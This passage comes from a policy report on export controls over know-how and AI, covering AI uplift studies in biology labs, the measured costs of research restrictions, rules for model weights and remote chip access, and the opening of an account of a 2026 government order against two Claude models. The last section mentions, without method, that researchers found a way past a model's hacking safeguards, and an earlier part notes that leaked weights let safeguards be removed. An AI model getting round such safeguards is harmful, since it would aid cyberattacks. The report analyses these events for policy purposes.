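*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot that, like the Hong trial, compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had only the internet. The pilot had at most ten participants, too few to establish much.

More recent work has tended to test the AI systems themselves. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects, up to a point where the scientists had to decide what to do next. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for matching the laboratory's decision. They interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the relevant knowledge, so they seem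 to have lacked judgement about when to use it. This judgement is close to the expert skill that Jia and colleagues think takes years to develop. A company that sells work in this area produced the benchmark, and its scoring uses the laboratory's actual decision as the right answer, although another choice might have been as good.

OpenAI has also introduced a test of 100 routine tasks, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, because, it said, earlier tests relied on the tidy images in published papers. Real results are often ambiguous, and beginners need the most help with ambiguous results.

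Robots could make hands-on human skill less important. *LabApprentice* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs for laboratory robots and instruments, while people still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged whether each step had succeeded. If such systems become common, a laboratory could buy some of the skill that its staff would otherwise have to learn. A government might then want to control the machines themselves, as it does with machine tools.

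None of these tests compares an AI model with a human teacher. The Hong trial compared having AI with not having it, and neither group had a mentor. A more useful trial for export policy would add a group with an experienced technician on call. If the AI group did almost as well as the mentored group, controls on teaching would protect less than they used to, but the old advice to watch the teachers would still hold if the mentored group did far better.

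An AI tutor that answers students' questions doesn't necessarily teach them. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues report a university trial with 2,379 undergraduates, some of whom had access to a tutor inside their course. Within the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. Students with the tutor also took much less part in the course's online activities. The results suggest that some students let the tutor replace work they would have learned from, but they don't show how a student with no teacher would do, because the university added the tutor to courses that already had teachers.

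### How far each kind of evidence reaches

The histories follow real, funded projects for years, through to success or failure. Their weakness is that skill, secrecy, materials and management all vary at once. Historians also pick cases partly because something went wrong in an interesting way, and a team that succeeded from a textbook without trouble would give them little to write about. Collins's study is the least affected by this selection, because he looked for every British laboratory that was trying to build the laser, including those that failed, but it covers only seven laboratories and one device.

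Random assignment deals with many of those problems. The two groups in the Hong trial started out alike, so a large difference at the end would probably have been due to the AI. But the trial lasted only eight weeks, the organisers supplied the materials, and the participants were beginners. Export officials are more often concerned with a company or a weapons laboratory that already employs trained people. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may gain more from AI than novices do, because they ask better questions and can recognise a wrong answer. If so, a trial with novices understates what a skilled rival would gain.

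The histories and experiments agree more than the debate over tacit knowledge suggests. Trained people can work out much of a design from documents. Building something that works usually takes practice and someone who has done it before, though the practice sometimes takes less time than experts expect. Controls on documents therefore mainly delay recipients who already have the practical skill, while controls on teaching delay those who don't.

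### Work that stays on a computer

The gap between a design and a working object is much smaller in software, because the computer runs the design itself. A programmer who copies a program gets every instruction in it, whereas a physicist copying a laser could leave a wire too long. The program may still fail on a different computer, but an error message often shows where, and the programmer can paste that message into an AI model and try again within minutes. A beginner growing cells has to notice that they look unhealthy, describe this in words, and perhaps wait days to see whether the advice helped.

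Experiments with purely digital tasks fit this explanation. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices biology problems that they could solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, although the models were of much the same generation as those in the Hong trial. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison, but that comparison favours the novices because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was small and some of its tests were multiple-choice, but the contrast with the laboratory result is large. The review of AI and biosecurity gives the same explanation for it.

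The models often did better alone than the novices did with the models' help. In digital work, then, a user may not need to learn the skill, because the model can do the task. The user's contribution may even make the result worse. The Bucy task force had in mind a different kind of transfer, in which the receiver learned to do the work.

AI research is mostly digital, so it should depend less on hands-on skill than chip-making or biology does, but it still needs some tacit knowledge. Collins thought that even pure mathematics rests partly on unwritten rules, such as knowing when two uses of the symbol *x* mean the same thing. Researchers also have to judge which of many possible experiments is worth a week of expensive computing, and the LabBench results suggest that AI agents still find such choices difficult, at least in biology. Training a very large model is in some ways like running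 a chip plant, because it involves thousands of chips that can fail and a mistake may not show for weeks.

AI models also make the old distinction between documents and people harder to apply. MacKenzie and Spinardi defined tacit knowledge partly as knowledge that nobody can store or pass on by impersonal means alone. When an experienced engineer leaves, the skill leaves too, and a company that wants it has to hire the engineer. An AI model may also have skills that nobody, including its developers, can write down as instructions. But those skills are stored in its weights, so anyone who copies the file and has the computers to run it gets all of them at once.

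## Measured costs of restricting knowledge and researchers

Controlling know-how can do harm even when the control works, because some of the people who lose access would have put the know-how to good use. This harm is hard to measure for export controls because licence records don't include, for example, an engineer whom nobody hired. The main quantitative studies therefore measure the effects of similar restrictions: secrecy orders on patents, the collapse of scientific contact during a war, and American investigations of researchers with ties to China.

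### Inventions the Patent Office kept secret

From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep an application secret, and it withheld the patent for as long as the order lasted. It issued about 11,200 of these orders during the Second World War, on inventions from radar to synthetic rubber. At first, inventors could not appeal. In November 1945 the government lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once.

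Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used archival lists to identify 6,353 patents that had been under secrecy orders. For every ten-percentage-point increase in the share of a firm's wartime applications in a field that the Patent Office made secret, the firm's chance of patenting in that field in 1946–50 was about 2.7 points lower. The gap lasted until at least 1960. Among firms with fewer than 20 patents before the war, the chance was about 6.7 points lower.

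Gross then looked at whether other inventors built on the secret patents. Because officials tended to pick the more important inventions for secrecy, he compared secret patents filed in different years. Under the mass release, an application filed in 1940 typically stayed secret for years and one filed in 1945 for only months. Among firms without wartime government research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, after he allowed for changes among ordinary patents in the same class. The difference came mostly from inventions filed three or four years later and then faded. Secrecy seems to have prevented a generation of follow-on work, but the ideas weren't permanently lost to other inventors.

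He found no such loss for firms with government research contracts. Those firms could get permission to share secret inventions, especially with military suppliers, which may explain the difference. If so, a system that licenses sharing among trusted partners could avoid some of the damage.

The citation record is incomplete because the Patent Office began printing citations only in 1947, but Gross got similar results when he tracked new technical words from the patents' titles instead. A secrecy order is also much harsher than an export control, which is a larger problem for applying the results to export policy. It stopped inventors from telling other Americans about their inventions and deprived them of patent rights, whereas the EAR let a company patent an invention at home and show it to any American. The study can't separate the harm caused by missing information from that caused by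 missing patents, so its figures probably overstate the harm an export control on the same inventions would have done.

### Science after 1914

The First World War cut scientists off from colleagues and journals in enemy countries, and a boycott of German and Austrian scientists continued after the fighting ended. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. The war reduced the flow of knowledge between countries and made the scientists who depended on foreign research less productive, according to the summary of the study in *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024).

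The comparison removes the effects of war that fell equally on both groups, such as general shortages of money and staff. It can't remove every difference, because fields that depended on foreign work may also have suffered in other ways. The war also blocked access to published research, which most export controls exclude. The study is therefore better evidence for keeping that exclusion than against controls on private know-how.

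### Investigations of researchers with ties to China

The restrictions most like a deemed-export rule are those on people. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative to counter economic espionage. In many of its cases, prosecutors accused academics of hiding Chinese jobs or income from their funding agencies, which is not an export offence. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that officials openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and prosecuted two dozen. One was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT, whose laboratory closed after his arrest in January 2021. Prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later, and the Department ended the programme in early 2022.

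The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, had begun a separate set of investigations in August 2018. By July 2021 these had involved at least 214 scientists at 93 institutions, and 90% of the disclosed cases concerned money or activities in China.

Three studies use much the same method to estimate the effects of US–China tensions. Each measures how work changed after 2018 among researchers who had collaborated with partners in the other country, then subtracts the change among researchers whose foreign partners were elsewhere. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) covers American life scientists. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers American science and engineering more broadly, and *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and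 colleagues, 2025) covers researchers in China.

| Study | Affected group | Comparison group | Change relative to comparison group | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with Chinese co-authors | 78,086 with co-authors in other foreign countries | About 2% fewer medical and life-science papers; 10% fewer citations to them | Overlaps with the pandemic |
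| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors | 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less federal funding a year | Can't separate one policy from the general political climate |
| Aghion and colleagues | 23,662 researchers in China who relied on US co-authors | 17,858 who relied on European co-authors | 6% fewer citations; about 9% fewer papers in top journals | Assumes both groups would otherwise have followed the same path |

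The pandemic is a serious problem for all three studies, since China closed its borders for much of the period. Jia and colleagues address this best, because the decline in their data began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields that depended more on NIH money or on work with China. But they can't tell whether citations fell because the papers were worse or because other scientists became reluctant to cite them.

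Far more scientists were affected than were investigated. Researchers with Chinese co-authors did worse at most universities, and the decline was no greater at universities where the press had reported an investigation. Some of the 12 scientists Jia and colleagues interviewed had stopped starting projects with China because a paperwork mistake could bring intense scrutiny. Several had relied on Chinese laboratories for equipment or to recruit students, and the data show no offsetting rise in work with other countries.

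### Lost grants and changed subjects

The grant data cover only awards, so a fall in federal funding could mean that agencies turned scientists down or that scientists stopped applying. The survey by Xie and colleagues suggests that fear of applying was part of the reason. Between December 2021 and March 2022, they questioned 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% said they now wanted to avoid applying. Among those who did, 84% feared legal liability for a mistake on a form, and 66% worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion.

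The survey has no comparison group, and frightened people had more reason to answer it. Xie and colleagues warn that both problems likely exaggerate the harm. The survey also measures what people intended to do, which can differ a lot from what they do. Still, researchers' fear of making a mistake on a form is relevant to export controls, because an employer who misapplies the control list also risks a heavy penalty for what may have been an honest mistake.

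Li and colleagues found that American scientists with Chinese partners also moved further from their usual subjects. Overall, those who switched subjects lost less funding. But in the fields that lost the most scientists, including nanotechnology and electronics, those who switched lost even more. Switching also did not measurably reduce losses for scientists of Asian descent or those early in their careers.

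Not all of this switching is a cost from the government's point of view. An official who wants fewer joint electronics projects with China might be pleased that a specialist has moved to less sensitive work. The loss is clearer where people stopped publishing. By the end of 2021, 92% of the affected group were still active, compared with 95% of the others, a difference of roughly 200 scientists in a group of this size.

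### Students and scientists who went elsewhere

The United States would lose many scientists and engineers if Chinese researchers stayed away. Students from China on temporary visas earned about 17% of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, according to Xie and colleagues, and about 87% of Chinese graduates had stayed in the country to work.

Flynn and colleagues studied where academics train and work, using public CVs from ORCID, a website where academics list their education and jobs. Their data cover 129,223 people who started doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who entered became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. Ethnically Chinese researchers already in the United States became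 8–11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing.

The CVs come only from people who chose to post them, and an algorithm guessed each person's ethnicity from their name. The timing is a bigger obstacle to blaming a particular rule, because many of the changes began around 2016, before the China Initiative existed. The changes also affected ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries and were larger in Republican-leaning states. Flynn and colleagues attribute them mainly to perceived hostility.

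If that is right, the figures are a poor estimate of the harm a carefully explained licensing rule would do. But they also suggest that a government can't limit the effects of a nationality rule to the people it legally covers. A Chinese-American citizen needs no licence to see controlled technology, but may still decide that working in a sensitive field isn't worth the trouble.

Although 61% of survey respondents had thought about leaving the United States, few established scientists have gone to China. Xie and colleagues describe the number who returned as very small relative to the Chinese-American scientific workforce. By 2018 the yearly number of junior scientists going back was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, and by 2021 it was five to six times that level outside the life sciences. The investigations may have sped up this rise, but Chinese universities were offering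 more money and better jobs throughout the period.

### What happened to research in China

If a restriction is meant to slow a rival, lost output in China is arguably a benefit to the United States. Aghion and colleagues found such a loss. The Chinese researchers in their study replaced their lost American co-authors with people who had weaker publication records, and the quality of the researchers' own work fell. The damage was greatest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

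Flynn and colleagues studied researchers in China who had relied on American science and found little or no decline in their output. Their result may differ from that of Aghion and colleagues because the two studies measure different kinds of dependence. Aghion and colleagues selected people who had written papers with Americans, whereas Flynn and colleagues, as Aghion's team describes their design, compared people who cited American papers with people who cited British ones. On this reading, the tensions after 2018 hurt Chinese researchers' work by making it harder to collaborate with Americans but left their access to American papers largely intact, as the Bucy task force and the Corson panel would have expected.

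Aghion and colleagues also estimate that researchers in China would have published about 72,000 papers in top journals in 2021, rather than about 60,000, had they not lost American partners. This rough estimate applies the results for heavily dependent researchers to a much larger population and attributes the whole fall in joint papers to American policy. The estimated loss across all Chinese publications was only 4%, and Aghion and colleagues conclude that China's upward trend was unchanged.

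American research slowed too. Jia and colleagues found that the fields in which the affected scientists lost the most citations also grew more slowly in both the United States and China, relative to 48 other countries. This is only a correlation across fields, but it does not support the idea that the United States gained while China lost. Much of the measured damage was also in medicine and biology, where slowing a Chinese laboratory usually does little for American security.

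### Whether sensitive fields closed

In *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) found that the share of China's publications with a foreign co-author has fallen since 2018 in every field she could analyse, largely because purely domestic research grew so fast. The share fell by about 3 to 6 percentage points in fields such as computer science, materials science and engineering, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as psychology and nursing. A well-aimed policy would instead reduce collaboration mostly in fields with military uses.

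Wagner states that her figures are not an estimate of what the policies caused. They also combine China's partners in all countries, so a move from American to European co-authors could go unseen. *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian security think tank ASPI, looks directly at the United States and China and finds that their joint research on critical technologies peaked in 2019. It takes this as a sign that the policies are working, although the United States remains China's largest research partner.

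Wagner also sampled the titles and abstracts of computer-science papers. Security-related words became rarer in papers from China while becoming more common worldwide. The sample is small and the result preliminary, but researchers may have kept doing the same work and described it differently. If so, an agency that searches abstracts for sensitive words would wrongly conclude that risky research had declined.

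### The price of compliance

None of these studies measures what universities and companies spend on complying with export rules. Some of that spending is on ordinary administration, such as classifying technology, screening visitors and waiting for licences. The cost of waiting can be roughly estimated. If an engineer who earns $150,000 a year did nothing useful for the 62 days that an average application took in 2025, the employer would lose about $25,000. At that rate, the 942 deemed-export applications of 2021 would have cost employers about $24 million in salaries for idle engineers. This is a small sum for the industries concerned, and most engineers would have had other work to do.

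The larger cost is probably in projects that never start, which compliance budgets don't record. Steve Eisner, Stanford's director of export compliance, said in 2018 that Stanford, Harvard, MIT and other leading universities refuse export-controlled work as a matter of policy, so that every student can take part in research. Wider controls on AI or robotics could therefore cut universities off from company funding, according to Axios' *Trump administration's proposed export controls could hinder tech research*, which quotes him.

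Two university associations, the Association of American Universities and the Council on Governmental Relations, surveyed American universities in the 2000s about contract clauses that limited publication or foreign staff. Such surveys can show that universities regularly face these clauses, but counting the clauses doesn't measure their cost. One university may persuade the sponsor to delete the clause, another may accept it and risk losing the fundamental-research exclusion, and a third may turn the money down. To estimate the cost, researchers would need to know how often each of these happens and whether another laboratory does the work when a university turns it down.

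### Foreign researchers in American AI

AI companies would be unusually exposed to a rule based on nationality. Just Security cites an estimate by CSET that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. According to MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker, which the article also cites, 38% of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. As the article describes it, this figure covers researchers wherever they work, so the share at American companies could be quite different.

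Neither figure measures how many people a deemed-export rule would affect. Both may include green-card holders, whom the rule exempts, and Americans who studied abroad. The number affected also depends heavily on which countries the rule covers. A control like the one on gate-all-around transistors would mainly affect Chinese nationals, while a licence requirement for every foreign person would also affect Canadians and Indians. In June 2026 an order requiring licences for all foreign persons led Anthropic to lock its own foreign staff out of two models.

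Suppose an AI company has 100 researchers, 70 of them born abroad. If 30 of those 70 have become citizens or permanent residents, a rule covering all foreign persons would affect the other 40. If 15 of those 40 are Chinese nationals, a rule aimed at China would affect 15. The company would need these numbers to estimate a rule's effect, and the public data don't include them.

The loss might also exceed these workers' share of the staff. Aghion and colleagues found that when Chinese researchers lost American co-authors, their top-journal output fell about four times as much as the Americans' share of the authorship would suggest. If AI teams are similar, shutting out one specialist could hold up several colleagues who are allowed to see everything. AI teams may well differ, though, because the result comes from academic papers and a company can reassign people in ways that a university group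 can't.

### Harms that did not happen

A control on know-how is supposed to prevent events such as a rival army getting a better engine. Studies of papers, patents and grants can measure a control's harm to research but not the military harm it prevented, so their findings alone can't show that the control is unwise.

*The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022) argued that the programme had few benefits to offset its costs. Thorp, the editor-in-chief of the *Science* journals, wrote that it had found very little evidence of trade secrets passing to China. This is an editorial, and a lack of recorded transfers is weak evidence, as it was for the Corson panel. The programme might also have deterred transfers by people who were never charged.

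Gross comes closest to measuring a benefit. He took 1,143 word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked their use in other patents and in books that Google had scanned. Until 1945, words from secret patents spread no more than words from ordinary ones. Use of the words from secret patents jumped once the government lifted the secrecy orders, but use of words from patents that officials had considered for secrecy and left open did not. The orders apparently kept sensitive inventions out of print.

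However, an enemy can still obtain an invention that is kept out of print. The Soviet Union stole information about the atomic bomb, although the study leaves out patents from that project, which mostly stayed secret after 1945. The study also doesn't estimate the value of the delay that secrecy achieved, which could depend heavily on timing, since a radar design might have been very valuable to Germany in 1943 but almost worthless two years later.

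Without such a value, officials can at least work out how effective a control must be to justify its cost. Suppose a control costs firms and universities $100 million a year and is meant to prevent a $10 billion harm. It is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance of that harm by more than one percentage point. If officials can't defend a reduction of that size, they should narrow the control. Critics should consider the harm the control might prevent as well as its cost.

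Researchers could also measure how much controls delay foreign firms. Control lists often set numerical thresholds, and governments sometimes raise them. Economists could compare how quickly foreign firms mastered similar technologies just above and just below a threshold, then check whether progress sped up when the threshold moved. If firms advanced equally fast on both sides, the control probably caused little delay. This method would work best for machine tools and chips, whose performance outsiders can test, and less well for know-how that a foreign laboratory keeps secret.

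## Rules for AI model weights and for remote use of chips

Officials can write control list entries for machine tools and chips in terms of measurable performance, but there is no agreed measure of that kind for AI models. The US government has still made two general attempts to cover AI in the EAR. In January 2025 it added the weights of large models to the control list. In November 2026 it withdrew that entry and restricted chips according to who would use them over a network.

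### The list entry for weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the last week of the Biden administration. It limited how many advanced AI chips most countries could buy. It also created list entry 4E091 for model weights, the first control of its kind according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence. Officials would normally approve licences for 18 partner countries, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and refuse them for all others.

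BIS singled out weights because a model is useless without them. A rival can often find or reconstruct a model's design and code, but training new weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who has the weights can also remove the developer's safeguards more easily than someone who only uses the model through an app. A single leak could be permanent, because a terrorist group that obtained the file could keep the model's full capabilities, and officials would struggle to stop further copies.

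BIS used the number of training operations as a stand-in for what a model could do. For a given design, more computation generally produces a more capable model. But designs improve, and BIS itself said that closed models were ahead partly because their developers had found algorithms that got more capability from the same computation. A developer with good enough algorithms could therefore build a dangerous model below the threshold. The count also excluded the work of collecting and preparing training data, so a small model trained on a large model's answers might have escaped control. BIS said it would consider better measures as they became available.

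BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations because models trained with less computation were already in use around the world and available from foreign suppliers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* puts this at roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the entry initially covered no existing model. China's October 2026 draft uses the same figure alongside other tests.

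BIS classed model weights as technology, which made them subject to the deemed-export rule. The legal test for a release depends on what an inspection reveals, which is a poor guide to the risk from weights. An engineer can learn a chip recipe by seeing it on a screen, but would learn almost nothing by looking at a model's billions of numbers. Someone who copies the file, however, takes away the whole model. The problem would seldom have arisen, because BIS exempted foreign employees of companies headquartered in the United States or the partner countries.

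### Models trained abroad

The Diffusion Rule also covered models that foreign companies trained in their own countries. BIS did this by treating a data centre as a factory, its chips as major components and the weights as the product. If the chips were subject to American export rules, so were the weights. A company in Paris that trained a model above the rule's threshold on such chips would have had to follow American law when it sent the weights to Brazil.

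A broad exception let companies headquartered in the partner countries move weights abroad without a licence if they stored them in a facility that met BIS's security standards. It did not cover moves to Macau or to countries under American arms embargoes, such as China. The Paris company could have kept a copy in its own data centre in São Paulo, but BIS would probably have refused it a licence to give one to a Brazilian company.

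AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a copy of the rule in an online archive, includes a warning for American cloud providers that help train a listed model for a customer from outside the partner countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to take the model abroad. If the customer did so without a licence, the provider might have aided a violation.

BIS put no new limits on using a model through an app or an API. The Brazilian company could therefore have asked the Paris company's model any question, although it couldn't have obtained its weights.

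### Why open weights stayed free

BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It also thought that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use them to study safety, and small companies could use them to build products such as translation tools. The decision was consistent with the rest of the EAR, which don't control published technology.

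This created the same paradox as with a published chip recipe, because a developer that couldn't get a licence to send its weights to one company in Brazil could still post them online, where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download them.

BIS also exempted any closed model that had taken less training than a developer would need to match the best open model. This was sensible, since there is little reason to steal a model weaker than a free one, but it meant that foreign developers could change which American models were controlled. If a Chinese company released an open model better than a dozen American closed ones, all twelve could become exempt at once. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to judge which open model was the most powerful, and they would have had to reassess after every major release.

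### Whether the rule was rescinded

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule. In a separate statement, the Commerce Department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Seven Republican senators had argued that the rule would push other countries towards cheap Chinese substitutes.

Accounts of that announcement differ. Despite its title, Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports in its summary only that the Commerce Department had initiated a rescission. According to an update to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to publish a formal notice.

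According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule of 19 November 2026 removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including entry 4E091, from the regulations. The Diffusion Rule should therefore be described as "not enforced" from May 2025 and as "rescinded" only from November 2026, 18 months later.

Two parts of the Diffusion Rule remain in law. One is a licence exception for companies that make or store advanced chips bound for permitted customers. The other extends American jurisdiction over certain foreign-made advanced chips to every destination. The control list no longer has a specific entry for model weights, and the June 2026 order on two Claude models concerned one company's products.

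The Diffusion Rule had moved an older licence requirement, which covered chips for the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, to a different section of the regulations. The delay left exporters unsure whether that requirement still applied, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did. Nobody ever had to comply with the weights control, so there are no results from which to judge whether it would have slowed anyone down.

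### Renting a chip without exporting it

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one remotely. For example, its engineers in Shanghai could use a chip in a Malaysian data centre. For years BIS did not treat this remote use as an export.

It set out its position in three advisory opinions, which are answers to questions about particular situations. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises them:

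- In 2009 BIS advised that a company renting out computing power does not export what its customers make with it. A customer who creates controlled technology on the rented machines and sends it abroad is the exporter.
- In 2011 it concluded that the provider therefore needs no deemed-export licences for foreign IT staff who have access to customers' controlled data.
- In 2014 it advised that letting customers use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, provided they don't download it.

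The opinions made sense for ordinary cloud services. The 2014 opinion let online software companies grow without treating every foreign login as a possible export. But the opinions applied to particular facts, and BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

Their reasoning became a problem when BIS began restricting shipments of advanced chips to China in October 2022. Renting a chip remotely gives the user nearly everything that makes it worth controlling, while using a design program without downloading anything gives only limited use of the program. Chinese companies could generally still use restricted chips remotely if the chips were in the United States or third countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes cloud access as a path of least resistance for buyers trying to get around the chip controls.

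### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would allow BIS to require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item remotely over a network, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The new bill was before the Senate Banking Committee in March 2026 and does not appear to have become law since.

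Although its sponsors were mainly concerned about AI chips, the House text covers any item under American export jurisdiction. That could include an AI model that a foreign customer uses through an API. BIS would have to decide which items and customers to cover. The Senate version's examples include training models that can help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out offensive cyber operations.

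Senator Dave McCormick, who introduced the Senate version, said that existing law gave BIS no authority to require a licence for this kind of access. BIS issued a rule anyway in November 2026, using its existing power over chip exports.

### The November 2026 rule

A supplier now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The licence covers the chips, but it is required because of who will use them remotely.

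Computing power counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Perkins Coie equated the Diffusion Rule's cap of 790 million TPP per country with roughly 50,000 high-end AI chips, so the new threshold equals about 760 of those chips. They would need more than four years of nonstop, full-speed work on 16-bit numbers to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers many customers who could adapt or run existing models but couldn't train one of the size that the Diffusion Rule listed.

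BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network as a single system, so an operator can't avoid the control by splitting one cluster among several buildings. A customer might still stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators. The control also applies when a data centre changes how it uses its chips. An operator in Malaysia that bought chips for local banks to use would need a licence before renting enough of them to a Chinese company to reach the threshold, even if it had bought the chips second-hand.

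The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat suggests that BIS's main leverage over foreign operators is their need for more American chips. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the rule's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements are contestable, so operators may challenge them.

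Another part of the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt from the remote-access control.

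The rule probably doesn't apply to chips in the United States either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the target as data centres in third countries. The licence requirement also depends on an export, a reexport or a transfer within a foreign country. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia causes none of these, at least on the traditional reading.

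The advisory opinions mostly still apply to other cloud services. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule narrows BIS's earlier position without entirely overturning it. The rule is less clear about a data centre that runs an AI model to answer a Chinese company's API requests. The company never controls the chips, but the data centre is arguably providing computing power "for" it, which is enough for the rule to apply.

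### Chips, weights and access compared

| | Chips | Weights | Remote access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials count it? | Yes, by number and processing power | Not usefully, because one copy is enough | Yes, from the provider's records |
| Can someone copy it? | Only with an advanced chip plant | Yes, almost instantly | No, but a customer can share an account |
| Can officials locate it? | Usually, unless someone has smuggled it | Not after a leak | They can find the data centre, but not always the real customer |
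| Can anyone recall it? | Rarely, though suppliers can refuse to send more | No | The provider can cut it off, but the customer keeps the results |

Chips fit export law best because they resemble the goods it was written for. Officials can set a quota for them, as a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register does for China. As a condition of a licence, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to customers in the United States. The rule also requires the Chinese buyer to screen its users, so that people whom BIS has barred don't get remote access. Even so, Chinese companies have bought restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries. Chip controls also protect less against theft of a finished model, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

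Model weights are the hardest kind of intangible technology to control after they leave the developer, because a thief can use them without an experienced engineer. Almost all protection has to come before the first leak, which is why BIS attached security standards to its exception for storing weights abroad.

Remote use of chips leaves a much better record than a conversation between engineers. A provider can see how much computing each customer uses and can end the service within minutes. The main weakness is the difficulty of identifying customers, since one may sign up through a company in Singapore that conceals its Chinese owner. Providers would have to investigate ownership much as banks do, and they lose business whenever they turn a customer away.

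Cutting off access also comes too late if the customer has already finished the work. Suppose a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia for six months, trains a model and downloads the weights. In the seventh month the data centre fails to get a licence and ends the rental. The company still has the model and can run it on its own computers.

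## The June 2026 order against foreign access to two Claude models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export law for the first time to restrict who could use an AI model. Its order affected customers who sent requests over a network and got answers, but never received the model's weights. The order lasted 18 days, and no court ruled on it.

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

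On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of what happened on Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. Fortune (2026) reports the same deadline, and its source said nobody had told the company of a national-security threat before then.

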